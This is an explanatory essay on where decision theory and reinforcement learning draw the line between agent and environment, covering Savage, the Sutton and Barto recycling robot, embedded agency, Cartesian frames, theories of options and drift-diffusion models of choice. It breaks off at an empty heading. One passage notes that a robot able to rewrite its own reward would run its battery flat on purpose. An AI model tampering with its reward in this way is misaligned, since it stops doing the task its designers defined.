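# Does the decision process belong inside or outside the agent? Decision theory's division between agent and environment

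## What decision theory puts in the agent and what it puts in the environment

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. Economists use it to model buyers and firms, statisticians to plan experiments, and philosophers to say what makes a choice rational. Computer scientists have built versions of it into machines that learn. These fields share a model with two parts, an agent and an environment. The agent is whatever the model treats as making the choice, such as a person, a company or a program. The environment is everything the model places outside the agent, and it responds to what the agent does.

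The decision process is what happens between facing a choice and making it, such as a person deliberating, a program running a search, or a brain gathering evidence until it settles on one movement. The usual model of choice leaves this process out. Perhaps a theory can ignore the process as long as it covers the inputs and outputs, or perhaps it has to describe the process as well. A stranger possibility is that the process belongs partly to the environment, because brains and computers are physical things that others can predict, copy and tamper with.

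### The table and the formula

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, R. A. Briggs explains the standard model with the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. The options are to take the umbrella or leave it at home. The states are rain and no rain, which the walker can't control. Each option combined with each state gives an outcome, and each outcome has a utility, a number for how much the walker wants it. Briggs sets the chance of rain at 0.6.

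| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 |
| Leave the umbrella | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 |

The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For an option f and states s₁, s₂ and so on:

EU(f) = P(s₁) × u(f(s₁)) + P(s₂) × u(f(s₂)) + …

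Here P(s₁) is the probability of the state s₁, and u(f(s₁)) is the utility of the outcome that f yields in that state. Taking the umbrella scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5. Leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. The rule is to pick the option with the highest score, so the walker should take the umbrella. Leaving it would score higher only if the chance of rain were below one half.

The utilities must represent more than a ranking of the outcomes. Briggs changes them to 4 for dry but encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free. The ranking stays the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4, because getting wet is no longer so much worse than carrying the umbrella.

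In this picture, the options, the utilities and the probabilities (usually read as degrees of belief) belong to the walker, and the weather belongs to the environment. In *Decision Theory*, the philosopher James M. Joyce (2005) writes, "The agent decides the row, the world decides the column." He adds the condition that the agent must not believe she can causally influence which column she is in.

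The best-known version of the model comes from the statistician Leonard Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954). Savage defines a state as a description of the world that leaves no relevant aspect undescribed, a consequence as anything that may happen to the person, and an act as a function that assigns a consequence to each state. He sees no point in distinguishing two acts that have the same consequences in every state. A choice made after an hour of careful thought is therefore the same act as that choice made by tossing a coin, unless the consequences include the hour or the coin toss.

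In Savage's omelette example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, still in its shell, that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl and risk the other five, break it into a saucer first and have a saucer to wash, or throw it away and perhaps waste a good egg. A decision table with only these three acts seems too simple, since a ruined omelette leads to another decision about breakfast. Savage therefore adds acts such as breaking the egg into the bowl and, if it is rotten, having toast. A complete plan of this kind is a policy, which specifies what the agent does in every situation it may meet. In Savage's scheme, the agent chooses the whole policy at once, and acts and decisions are timeless. Joyce reports that few decision theorists still think every sequence of decisions reduces to a single choice of plan.

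### Choosing again and again

Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which a program learns from numerical rewards, puts time back in. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give the standard picture in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook. At step t the agent receives a state Sₜ and picks an action Aₜ. The environment answers with a reward Rₜ₊₁ and a new state Sₜ₊₁, and the round begins again:

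S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂, S₂, …

The agent aims to collect as much reward as it can over the long run. In Savage's table, "state" refers to what the agent is unsure of. Its meaning shifts slightly in the loop, where it refers to the information the agent acts on. When that information covers everything in the past that bears on the future, researchers call the set-up a Markov decision process. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls the loop "the central picture" of the field.

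Sutton and Barto propose that any problem of learning to reach a goal can be reduced to three signals passing between an agent and its environment: actions, states and rewards. They intend this to hold whatever the agent's senses, memory and controls are like, but allow that the framework may not represent every such problem usefully.

The loop assumes little about the agent. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), David Abel and colleagues define an environment as a function from the history so far to probabilities for the next observation, and an agent as a function from the history so far to probabilities for the next action. They remark that swapping the sets of actions and observations turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. The definition doesn't require an agent to think, so a long enough lookup table would qualify.

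### Does the gap matter?

Neither the table nor the loop describes how the agent gets from what it believes and wants to what it does, how long that takes, or what machinery does it. Savage knew this. His ideal person makes no logical errors and so, as he points out, cannot be uncertain about any mathematical proposition that logic can decide. Such a person could give the ten-thousandth decimal of π on demand, which real people have to work out. Savage calls choosing one policy for a whole life "utterly ridiculous" and thinks nobody could plan even a picnic or a game of chess that way. He proposes first reducing the problem to a "small world" of manageable size, but admits that he has no rule for how to do this.

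On the interaction view, this gap is harmless because a theory of decision needs only what passes between agent and environment. The view is attractive because it is general. Savage remarks that a theory meant for people may apply as well, or even better, to families, corporations and nations, none of which has a single brain to examine. The same model fits a robot. Joyce adds another defence, that expected utility is a way of assessing what decision procedures produce and was never meant to be one itself. Rational agents act as if they maximised expected utility, but they need not calculate it. A walker who takes the umbrella out of habit does as well by this test as one who multiplied 0.6 by 5.

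The interaction view is different from behaviourism about preference, though the two are easily confused. Behaviourism holds that preferring one thing to another is just being disposed to choose it. Savage leaned towards it because he wanted to determine what people prefer from their decisions and distrusted their answers to introspective questions. Most philosophers now take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, as Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson report in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). One can accept this and still hold the interaction view. Decision theory then describes the agent's real beliefs and desires and omits only how these lead to the act.

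The process view is that a theory of decision must also represent the decision process inside the agent, because the way that process works can affect both what the agent chooses and whether the choice was sensible. The economist Herbert Simon gave this idea its classic form in *From Substantive to Procedural Rationality*. He called behaviour procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation, which can't be judged from the behaviour alone. If the walker takes the umbrella because of a coin toss, the choice may be right according to the table, but it is still poor by Simon's standard. The title of his *Rationality as Process and as Product of Thought* (1978) draws the same contrast.

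Which view seems better depends largely on what the theory is for. Lara Buchak (2009), reviewing *Decision Theory and Rationality* by José Luis Bermúdez, follows him in separating three uses: guiding someone who is deciding, assessing the decision, and explaining or predicting it. Bermúdez argues that if utility merely records choices, the theory cannot explain what causes them. He also thinks a bare record is too weak for assessment, because it rules nothing out in a new situation. But fixing that would take a fuller account of what is worth wanting, which need not mention thinking. Bermúdez holds that the theory cannot succeed in one use without succeeding in the others. Buchak doubts this, because an assessor may properly consider things the agent cannot deliberate about, such as how the agent set up the problem. If Buchak is right, the interaction view can be adequate for judging choices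 even if it is inadequate for explaining them.

Inputs and outputs alone don't determine which goal explains a system's behaviour. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) recall a classical result about inferring goals from behaviour: a reward of zero for everything is consistent with whatever an agent does. Similarly, an observer can describe a thermostat stuck at 20° equally well as broken or as an agent whose goal is 20°. To prefer one such description to another, the observer needs some further principle, and what happens inside the system is an obvious place to look for one.

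### Two complaints that come apart

Critics of the interaction view have two different complaints. The milder one accepts a clean division between agent and world but adds that facts about the inner process still matter. Christopher Burr, in *Embodied Decisions and the Predictive Brain*, describes a writer with a deadline whose productivity is falling. The writer could stop for lunch, make a coffee, press on to the word count, or do something else, and has to come up with these options unaided. Burr objects that traditional models leave out the time constraints that agents face, and the situation may change while an agent is still working out a response to it.

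The modeller can include the time and effort of thinking in the outcomes, or count another minute's thought as one more option. Sutton and Barto allow that some actions may be purely mental, such as choosing what to think about. But deciding how long to think also takes thought, and it is not obvious where the modeller should stop adding options.

The more radical complaint is that the clean division is false, because an agent is part of the world and so its decision process is too. The standard table is built on the opposite assumption, since Briggs requires that no state rule out any option. The largest world on Savage's list of examples is the entire past, present and future history of the universe, and a full description of that history includes what the walker does about the umbrella. Each such state therefore makes only one of the table's two rows possible and leaves the other without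 an outcome. Savage was tempted to use this world for every problem, but decided against it mainly because he found it vague. The clash with Briggs's condition is a weightier reason, since it arises in any world large enough to include whatever settles the agent's choice.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) illustrate the two situations with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He interacts with it only through the screen and the controller, so he can treat the game as a function that turns button presses into pixels. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. Her choice of action is itself a fact about that world, and since she will take only one action, it is unclear what it means for her to choose one that is better than the others.

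Alexei is a dualistic agent, one modeled as outside its environment and interacting with it only through fixed inputs and outputs. AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent, is also dualistic. Emmy is an embedded agent, one modeled as part of the environment it acts on. Demski and Garrabrant list four complications for her. She has no well-defined input or output channels. She is smaller than her world and cannot hold a complete model of it. She can reason about herself and try to improve herself. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her.

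Everitt, Leike and Hutter had drawn much the same distinction in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015), which calls the embedded case "physicalistic". They observe that a physicalistic agent can view its action both as the output it selects and as a consequence of properties of the environment. A dualistic agent in a known environment can decide by a straightforward expected utility calculation, but theorists disagree about which calculation an embedded agent should do. The two main proposals are causal and evidential decision theory.

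Either complaint can be true without the other. If Alexei needed ten seconds to work out a jump, he would lose the game, even though no part of his brain is in it. Even if Emmy decided instantly and without using any resources, a neighbour who knows how she thinks could still predict what she will do tomorrow and act on it today.

A defender of the interaction view can reply to both that the agent need not end at the skin. The agent-environment boundary separates what the agent controls outright in a model from everything else, and it often has more than one plausible location. Abel and colleagues borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person feeling their way with a stick, which may count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the division is specific to each agent, so what one agent counts as itself is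 part of another's environment. In *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) treat the decision table as one of many ways to divide up the world, and note that a corporation can be a single agent at one level of description and a sales department, a finance department and a janitor at another.

When a case seems to count against the interaction view, we therefore need to ask where the boundary lies, what a boundary there leaves out, and whether redrawing it would fix the problem.

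## A recycling robot and a car driver: where the line is drawn

Sutton and Barto's *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. It has sensors for finding cans, an arm and gripper for picking them up, a bin to put them in and a rechargeable battery. Parts of its control system interpret the sensors, steer the robot and move the arm. The agent is another part, which decides only how to go about getting cans, based solely on whether the battery's charge is high or low.

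When the battery is high, the agent can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one. When it is low, the agent can also go back to base and recharge. Searching brings in more cans than waiting, but it drains the battery, and if the battery runs flat, somebody has to rescue the robot and recharge it. Each can earns a reward of 1 and each rescue a reward of −3. In the table below, r_search and r_wait are the average numbers of cans from one step of searching or waiting. The probability that a search leaves a high battery high is α, and the probability that it leaves a low battery low, rather than flat, is β.

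| Battery now | Action | Battery next | Probability | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | search | high | α | r_search |
| high | search | low | 1 − α | r_search |
| low | search | low | β | r_search |
| low | search | high (after a rescue) | 1 − β | −3 |
| high | wait | high | 1 | r_wait |
| low | wait | low | 1 | r_wait |
| low | recharge | high | 1 | 0 |

These seven lines are enough to work out what the robot should do. Suppose that searching brings in 2 cans per step, waiting brings in 1, and α and β are both 0.5. Searching on a low battery then yields an average reward of 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5. A robot that searches when the battery is high and recharges when it is low earns about 1.33 per step in the long run, while one that always searches earns 0.75. If β rises to 0.9, always searching earns about 1.58 and becomes the better policy. The better policy therefore depends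 on the battery, and we can calculate it without knowing how the robot makes decisions.

### What the name describes

Despite its name, a Markov decision process describes the environment an agent faces, not how the agent decides. It centres on a function p(s′, r | s, a), the probability that taking action a in state s leads to the new state s′ and the reward r. The table summarises this function for the can-collecting robot. Sutton and Barto write that the Markov decision process "and agent together" produce the sequence of states, actions and rewards, which makes sense only if the agent is not already part of the process. The word "Markov" restricts only what the state must contain.

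Two robots with the same battery and the same office face the same Markov decision process, even if one looks up its next action in a list and the other simulates a thousand ways the afternoon could go before choosing. "Markov decision problem" would be a less misleading name, because the process doesn't include how the robot chooses its actions.

The name reflects a wider habit in the field. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) note that the standard mathematical model of an environment is the Markov decision process or one of its many variants, but that there is no clear equivalent for an agent. A popular learning method such as Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action will lead to, describes only one way an agent might work. Abel and his colleagues call this imbalance the "environment spotlight", and they want to keep the environment-centred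 approach but study the agent as well. Without a model of the agent, they argue, it is hard even to state general questions about where the agent ends or how limited computing power affects it.

### The limit of absolute control

Sutton and Barto's rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to its environment. A robot's motors, joints and sensors are therefore part of the environment, and so are a person's muscles, skeleton and eyes. The can-collecting robot's battery is also part of the environment, although it sits inside the robot, because the agent can't set it to high at will. The boundary marks "the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge". A person can, for example, know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still fail to solve it.

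A designer still has some freedom in where to draw the line between agent and environment. In one example, an agent running a vat of bacteria chooses target temperatures and stirring rates, and lower-level controllers operate the heaters. In another, an agent moving a robot arm sets the motor voltages itself, because fast and smooth movement needs direct control. A complicated robot may contain several agents at once, and one agent's decisions can be part of the state another agent faces.

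Taken strictly, the rule also puts much of the mind outside the agent, since people cannot change their beliefs at will and have only partial control over their memory or how fast they think. Sutton and Barto partly accept this. They allow a state to be entirely mental, such as being unsure where an object is or having just been surprised, so the agent receives its own doubt as input and responds to it. But they still call the agent "the learner and decision maker", which places the decision process inside the agent by definition. Most of that process would be outside under the rule, because an agent rarely has absolute control over how it learns or decides.

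The rule also makes the reward external, even when a computation inside the robot's casing produces it. Sutton and Barto treat the reward as external because it defines the task. If the can-collecting agent could change the −3 for a rescue into +3, it would gain by running its battery flat as often as possible. If it could set its reward to any number, it would have no reason to collect cans. The agent may know exactly how its rewards are calculated, as long as it cannot change the calculation.

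### Who rewards a rat?

Requiring reward to come from the environment seems to get animals wrong. A rat gets food from its environment, but it doesn't get a number for how good the food was. Its own brain evaluates the food, and the result depends on whether the rat is hungry. Animals also explore and play when nobody gives them anything for it, so the theory appears to cover working for a prize but not curiosity.

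Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, treats this as a common misunderstanding. He takes the agent in the diagram to be the component inside the animal that learns from reward, not the whole animal. Everything else in the animal is part of that component's environment, which he divides in two. The external environment is the world around the animal. The internal environment is the rest of its body and brain, including the "critic", the mechanism that turns events into reward signals. All reward signals therefore arise within the animal, whether the trigger is a pat on the head, a drink when thirsty, or a memory. The agent's actions can also be internal, such as releasing a hormone.

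Barto describes a rat experiment that shows why the split is useful. A researcher trained rats to run down an alley for food, and those trained while hungry ran faster than those trained when they were not hungry. A third group, trained while hungry but tested when they were not, slowed down at once, before they could learn that the food was now less rewarding. Barto handles such cases by giving the state two parts, one for conditions outside the animal and one for conditions inside it, such as hunger. A change in the internal part can then alter behaviour immediately, just as a change in the animal's surroundings could.

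Barto's reply answers the objection as stated, since the rat can produce its own rewards without the agent doing so, but it depends heavily on where the boundary is drawn. Many learning programs contain a second critic, on the agent's side, which learns to predict future reward and reinforces actions that improve the prediction. The animal's brain therefore contains one critic that counts as environment and another that counts as agent. Barto concedes that the theory takes the reward signal as given and is "not concerned with processes that generate reward signals". He regards this as an advantage, because the same mathematics then fits any source of reward. But it also means that the theory doesn't explain why the rat is curious, since the explanation lies in the processes that generate its rewards.

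Barto also resists using the new line to define curiosity, with a reward counting as intrinsic when it comes from the internal environment alone. It usually takes an unfamiliar object to make an animal curious, and whether the object is unfamiliar depends on the animal's memory. He concludes that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards lie on a continuum.

### What does a driver choose?

Sutton and Barto use driving a car as an exercise in where to draw the line between agent and environment. The driver's actions could be turning the wheel and pressing the pedals. The line could also be drawn farther out, where the tyres push against the road, or farther in, where the brain signals the muscles to twitch. At a much higher level, the actions could be choices of where to go. Sutton and Barto ask whether one of these is the right place for the line or whether the choice is free.

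Their rule of absolute control favours the innermost boundary, because a driver controls the tyres only if the steering works, and controls the wheel only if the arms do. Decision theorists face the same problem when they choose which options to list as the rows of a decision table. *Options as mentalia*, a conference abstract from 2026, says that theories of choice tend to start from a well-defined set of options and that philosophical work on where the set comes from is scarce.

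Suppose a driver has a trapped nerve and thinks there is a 0.1 chance that one arm will go dead during a left turn. Turning left successfully is worth 10, because it saves time. If the arm goes dead halfway through the turn, the car crashes, which is worth −100. Driving straight on is slower but doesn't require moving the arm, and is worth 5.

If the option is "turn left", its expected utility is 10. The formula weights each outcome by its probability given that the car turns left, which happens only if the arm works, so the crash gets a probability of zero. If the option is "decide to turn left", its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1, and the driver should go straight on, which is clearly the sensible answer.

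The philosopher Brian Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, uses this kind of failure to argue that people's options are always decisions and never outward acts. His example is Jane, a hiker who comes to a fast, thigh-deep creek. She is in fact able to cross it, but she seriously doubts that she is. Hedden thinks it would be bizarre to call her irrational for not crossing. He sets three conditions on anything that counts as an option for someone:

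1. The person is able to do it.
2. The person believes that they are able to do it.
3. It is also an option for anyone else with the same beliefs and desires.

The third condition rules out judging Jane differently from a twin who has the same thoughts but weaker legs. Neither can tell which one she is, so a theory on which one should cross and the other should go home would be useless to both. Crossing the creek fails this condition because it depends on the legs. Deciding to cross seems to meet all three conditions. Hedden borrows a view from the philosopher Michael Bratman, on which people can make any decision that they do not believe would be ineffective, so what they can decide depends only on their beliefs. The driver with the trapped nerve can decide to turn left, because she sees only a 0.1 chance that the decision will fail, but she could not if she were sure that the arm was dead.

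Hedden's proposal moves the line inward in time as well as in space. He describes a professor who is invited to write an article. The best plan is to accept and write it, but the professor expects to accept and then put it off forever, which would be the worst result. Hedden concludes that the professor should decline. "Accept and write" is not an option, because the professor can only make a decision now and doesn't believe that a decision to write would last. In effect, the professor's later self is part of the environment, and the professor has to predict what it will do.

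### Moving the line further in

People may not always control their decisions. Hedden considers a demon, borrowed from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, that watches someone's brain and strikes them down if they are about to make a certain decision. If that decision is to turn left, a driver with such a demon cannot make it, however closely their beliefs and desires resemble those of other drivers. Hedden argues that this driver has lost the capacities that rationality requires, so there is nothing they rationally ought to do.

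*Options must be external*, published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2020, uses the demon to make a general argument. For any driver and any decision that driver could make, there could be another driver with exactly the same mind whom a demon would stop from making it. The second driver is unable to make the decision, so by the first condition it isn't an option for that driver. By the third condition it isn't an option for the original driver either, since the two have the same beliefs and desires. The same reasoning applies to every decision, so nobody would ever have any options. *Options must be external* concludes that the third condition must be rejected, because we can't give up the requirement that people be able to do what they ought to do. A person's options would then depend partly on facts outside the mind.

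This argument is hard to resist if both conditions apply to everyone. Hedden saves them by restricting the theory to people without demons. But then whether the theory applies to a driver depends on something the driver cannot detect, and the third condition was meant to avoid that kind of dependence. Dropping the third condition is also a problem, because two drivers with the same thoughts and the same doubts about their arms could have different options, and neither would know which options they had.

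Outward options are also hard to define. The philosopher David Lewis proposed that an agent's options are the most detailed descriptions of the present act that the agent can make true at will, and that exactly one of them must hold in every possible case. The blog post *What are our options? (again)* tests this with Bob, who suspects, but is not sure, that the button in front of him works a light. It does, so he can make it true not only that he presses the button but also that he presses a light switch, which is more detailed. Every maximally detailed description of what he can do therefore includes the fact that the button is a light switch. None of them covers the case in which it is not, so the list fails Lewis's requirement and Bob has no options.

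One fix is to exclude from Bob's options whatever he does not control. One version requires that Bob could make each thing an option implies either true or false. According to the post, this still allows an odd option, pressing the button if and only if it is a light switch. Bob can bring this about by pressing, but he cannot know that he is doing so. These attempts suggest that we cannot use a list of options to find the boundary, because making the list already requires a view about what the agent controls.

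Wolfgang Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, thinks that both outward acts and decisions, as people ordinarily describe them, make poor options. He rejects outward acts for much the same reason as Hedden does. If raising an arm were an option, it would look good to anyone who doesn't want to be paralysed, because a person who raises an arm is not paralysed, but not wanting to be paralysed is no reason to raise an arm.

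He objects that ordinary descriptions of decisions are too coarse. A marksman aiming at a distant target adjusts thousands of combinations of force in his joints to suit the wind and the rifle. The description "he decides to shoot at the target" does not distinguish the way he holds the rifle from countless slightly different ways. An exact description of the forces would, but the marksman does not know what it would be. A driver steering through a bend is in the same position. People can also be wrong about what they have decided, so decisions are not as transparent as Hedden's argument needs them to be.

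Schwarz's own proposal starts from a robot whose decision module sends a command to the motors when it would be useful to go left. Usually the robot then moves left, but a glass wall or a slippery floor can prevent it. Schwarz gives each command a label in the robot's system of probabilities. The label stands for the command without describing the movement or the electrical signal. In his example, the robot learns from experience that when it picks this label, it moves left with probability 0.8 and stays put with probability 0.2. If it learns that the floor is wet, it can lower the first figure to 0.5. Schwarz suggests that people work in a similar way, and that their options are labels for inner control states, which may produce a movement, a shift of attention or a plan for the summer.

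This gives the right answer for the driver. The label for the turning command is assigned a 0.9 chance of a completed turn and a 0.1 chance of a crash, so its expected utility is −1. The can-collecting robot's table works the same way, as Schwarz points out for artificial agents in general. "Search" is only a name in that table, and the probability and reward columns contain everything that searching might lead to. In everyday cases Schwarz still accepts writing "turn left" in the rows, since the chance of a dead arm is usually too small to affect the result.

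Even moving the line inward to control states does not guarantee control, because the demon can interrupt a control state as easily as a decision. Schwarz, like Hedden, sets such cases aside. But moving the line does solve the problem for ordinary failures of arms, floors and steering. The error was putting the arm on the wrong side of the boundary, and it can be corrected without an account of how the driver deliberates, which is a point in favour of the interaction view.

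### The same program with two guarantees

A badly placed line leads the driver to a bad choice, but the line's position can matter even when it doesn't change what the agent does. Nan Jiang's *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) begins with programs that learn to play video games. These programs commonly shrink the screen image before passing it to a neural network. A researcher can count the shrinking as part of the environment, which makes the states small images, or as part of the agent, which makes them large ones. The program runs identically either way, but because the states differ, so does the value function, which gives the long-run reward to expect from each state.

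Jiang's simplest example has a single step and a single action. In the first description, the learner is equally likely to be in context A, where the action's reward is 1, or context B, where it is 0. The learner's method cannot distinguish the contexts and can only predict 0.5 for both. The second description has one context, in which the reward is 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the learner again predicts 0.5. The two descriptions are the same problem for the learner, because it receives the same rewards, makes the same prediction, and gets an average reward of 0.5 in both.

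A standard result guarantees that what the learner earns will be at least

v* − 2√(C(ε + ε_approx)).

Here v* is the value of the best policy, which is 0.5 in both descriptions. The number C measures how well the data cover the available actions, and equals 1 because there is only one action. The error from limited data, ε, is assumed to be zero. The last term, ε_approx, is the average squared gap between the true expected reward in each context and the closest prediction the learner can make.

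With one context, the true expected reward is 0.5 and the gap is zero, so the guarantee is 0.5. With two contexts, the expected rewards are 1 and 0, so the prediction is off by 0.5 in each. The average squared gap is then 0.25, and the guarantee falls to 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5, which is useless because no payment is below zero. Jiang notes that the example is artificial, since a learner with only one action can't choose badly. But the calculation applies the result in the ordinary way, and only the description differs between the two cases.

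His repair is to stop asking whether the prediction is right in each state. He calls a prediction rule f* valid if it meets two conditions. Its predictions must match the rewards on average, across the situations that the learner's possible policies would lead to. And any rival rule f′ that the learner could have used must do worse on the data, as measured by the average squared error L, by exactly the average squared difference between the two rules:

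L(f′) − L(f*) = ‖f′ − f*‖².

The prediction of 0.5 meets the first condition because the average reward is 0.5, and the second because no other prediction competes with it. The new guarantee is that the learner earns at least v(f*) − 2√(Cε), where v(f*) is what a policy based on f* earns. This bound is 0.5 under both descriptions, because both conditions depend on states only through the numbers the learner predicts in them, and these numbers stay the same wherever the boundary is.

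The repair changes the standard for judging the learner. The old result compared the learner with the best possible policy, but Jiang shows that this policy depends on where the boundary is drawn. In the extreme case, the environment's state includes the numbers that a computer will use to generate every chance event. Nothing is then random, and the best policy is that of a player who knows in advance how every coin will land. Comparing a real program with that player is a poor measure of how well the program has learned. Imitating the player can also teach a learner nothing useful. An expert who can see how a final coin has landed, and always wins by responding to it, has no reason to take the earlier steps that would improve the odds for a learner who can't see the coin.

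A fixed policy earns the same average reward wherever the boundary is drawn, and researchers can measure it by running the policy and adding up the rewards. Other results do depend on the boundary, but Jiang doesn't want to abandon them, because they rest on stronger assumptions that make the mathematics easier.

### Dividing the world into rows and columns

Garrabrant and colleagues give a general way to write down such divisions. A Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds has three parts: a set A of acts the agent can choose from, a set E of states the environment may be in, and a function, written as a dot, that assigns a world a · e in W to every act a and state e. The frame is named after Descartes, who separated the mind from the physical world, because it formally separates the agent from its environment. The driver with the trapped nerve fits a frame with two acts and two states.

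| | The arm works | The arm fails |
|---|---|---|
| Send the command to turn | the car turns left | the car crashes |
| Send no command | the car goes straight on | the car goes straight on |

Every combination of option and state in a decision table must be possible. This amounts to Briggs's condition that no state may rule out an option, and it gives a quick test for a misplaced boundary between agent and environment. "Turn left" passes if the states are only kinds of weather, but fails if they include the condition of the driver's arm, because an injured arm could make the turn impossible.

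Garrabrant and colleagues, like Savage, treat two rows with the same entries as one act. Their theory can also relate one frame to another. For example, someone who has made a commitment has fewer rows than before and counts as a "subagent" of the person who was still free to choose. Hedden's professor could become such a subagent by committing to write the article, if the commitment would hold.

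None of this settles which frame to use, since a frame can put the line anywhere that passes the test. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue that whether something is an agent at all can only be answered relative to a chosen frame. They use "frame" more broadly than Garrabrant and colleagues do. They start from a common account that sets four conditions for an agent: it is distinct from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue that goal. They then argue that applying each condition requires a prior commitment from the observer.

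The boundary is the most obvious of these commitments, and Abel and colleagues cite Jiang's work for it. Whether a system is the source of its actions can depend on which causes the observer includes in a model. A wall moves when a wrecking ball knocks it over, but it seems wrong to call the wall the source of that movement. Adaptation raises a similar problem. A driver who always brakes at red lights and always goes at green ones adapts in the sense that the driver's behaviour changes with the circumstances. But the driver is also following one fixed rule that experience never alters, and in that sense does not adapt. Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical and leave a proof and a formal definition of a frame to later work.

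They call the observer's commitments "arbitrary", which seems stronger than their argument supports. They show that the observer needs some commitment that the system's inputs and outputs do not supply, but it doesn't follow that any commitment is as good as any other. They partly accept this, since they leave open how to choose a frame and suggest that one might prefer the frame that best predicts or explains what the system does. If that is a good reason for choosing a frame, the choice is not arbitrary.

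The driver's case shows how a frame can be wrong for a purpose. If a driver has an unreliable arm, a model that lists "turn left" as an option leads to advice that carries a one-in-ten chance of a crash, so anyone who wants to arrive safely has reason to reject the model. When the arms and the steering are sound, drawing the line at the muscles, the wheel or the tyres leads to the same advice, so someone who only wants to know which way to drive can choose any of the three.

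## Judging moving dots: is a choice a pattern of behaviour or a process in the brain?

Moving the line between agent and environment inward was enough in the case of the driver with the trapped nerve, because the only question was what the driver should do. Psychologists and neuroscientists also want to know how long a choice takes and why it sometimes goes wrong. Much of their evidence comes from a task in which a person or a monkey watches a cloud of dots and reports which way it is moving.

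Some of the dots move together, to the left or to the right, and the rest jump about at random. The percentage that move together is the motion strength. The neuroscientists Jamie Roitman and Michael Shadlen published a well-known version of the experiment in 2002, and Boahen (2013), in *BioE332 Lecture 2*, reproduces their methods and data. Two monkeys looked at the centre of a screen, with a target on either side of it. When they were ready, they answered by looking at the target that the dots seemed to be moving towards, and a correct answer earned them a drink. Adding up the trials for both directions gives these results:

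| Motion strength | Correct answers | Average time for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2% | 64% | 0.81 seconds |
| 6.4% | 78% | 0.76 seconds |
| 12.8% | 94% | 0.67 seconds |
| 25.6% | 99.5% | 0.54 seconds |
| 51.2% | 100% | 0.42 seconds |

Stronger motion made the monkeys faster and more accurate. When no dots moved together, there was no right answer, and the monkeys took about 0.83 seconds to choose.

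### Counting up to a threshold

The drift-diffusion model explains both columns of results with one mechanism. The brain adds up noisy evidence for each direction and answers once the total reaches a threshold.

A simplified version works in separate glimpses. Suppose that the dots are really moving right, that the viewer gets a new glimpse every 50 milliseconds, and that each glimpse points right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4. The viewer keeps a tally, which starts at 0, rises by 1 for each glimpse to the right and falls by 1 for each glimpse to the left. At +3 the viewer answers "right", and at −3 "left". One run might go like this:

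| Glimpse | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | right | left | right | right | left | right | right |
| Tally | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The viewer answers "right" after seven glimpses, or 350 milliseconds. With a threshold of 2, the viewer would have given the same answer after four of those glimpses. With the original threshold, the viewer would have wrongly answered "left" after 150 milliseconds if the first three glimpses had all pointed left by chance.

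If each glimpse is right with probability p and the threshold is k, the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ),

and the average number of glimpses is k(2P − 1)/(2p − 1). A few values show how the model behaves:

| Chance that a glimpse is right | Threshold | Correct answers | Average glimpses | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 77% | 8.1 | 0.41 seconds |
| 0.6 | 6 | 92% | 25.2 | 1.26 seconds |
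| 0.8 | 3 | 98% | 4.8 | 0.24 seconds |

Clearer glimpses make the viewer faster and more accurate, as in the monkeys' results. Raising the threshold makes the viewer more accurate but slower. Shadlen and Gold (2004) use this tradeoff between speed and accuracy to measure how a decision forms. The same animal can favour either one. *A neural mechanism of speed-accuracy tradeoff in macaque area LIP* describes two monkeys that did the dots task under both a high-speed and a high-accuracy regime.

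The full model replaces the glimpses with a continuous flow of evidence. In a short time dt, the tally x changes by

dx = v dt + s dW,

where v is the drift, or the average rate at which evidence builds up, s is the amount of noise, and dW is a random fluctuation. With thresholds at a and −a, the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(−2va/s²)) and the average decision time is (a/v) tanh(va/s²). Modellers add a constant for the time it takes to see the dots and move the eyes.

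The monkeys' errors were usually slower than their correct answers, but this simplest version predicts that both take the same time on average. For one of the two targets at 12.8% strength, errors took 0.78 seconds and correct answers 0.67. Modellers can fix the prediction by letting the drift vary from trial to trial or by lowering the threshold as time passes.

### What the decision table leaves out

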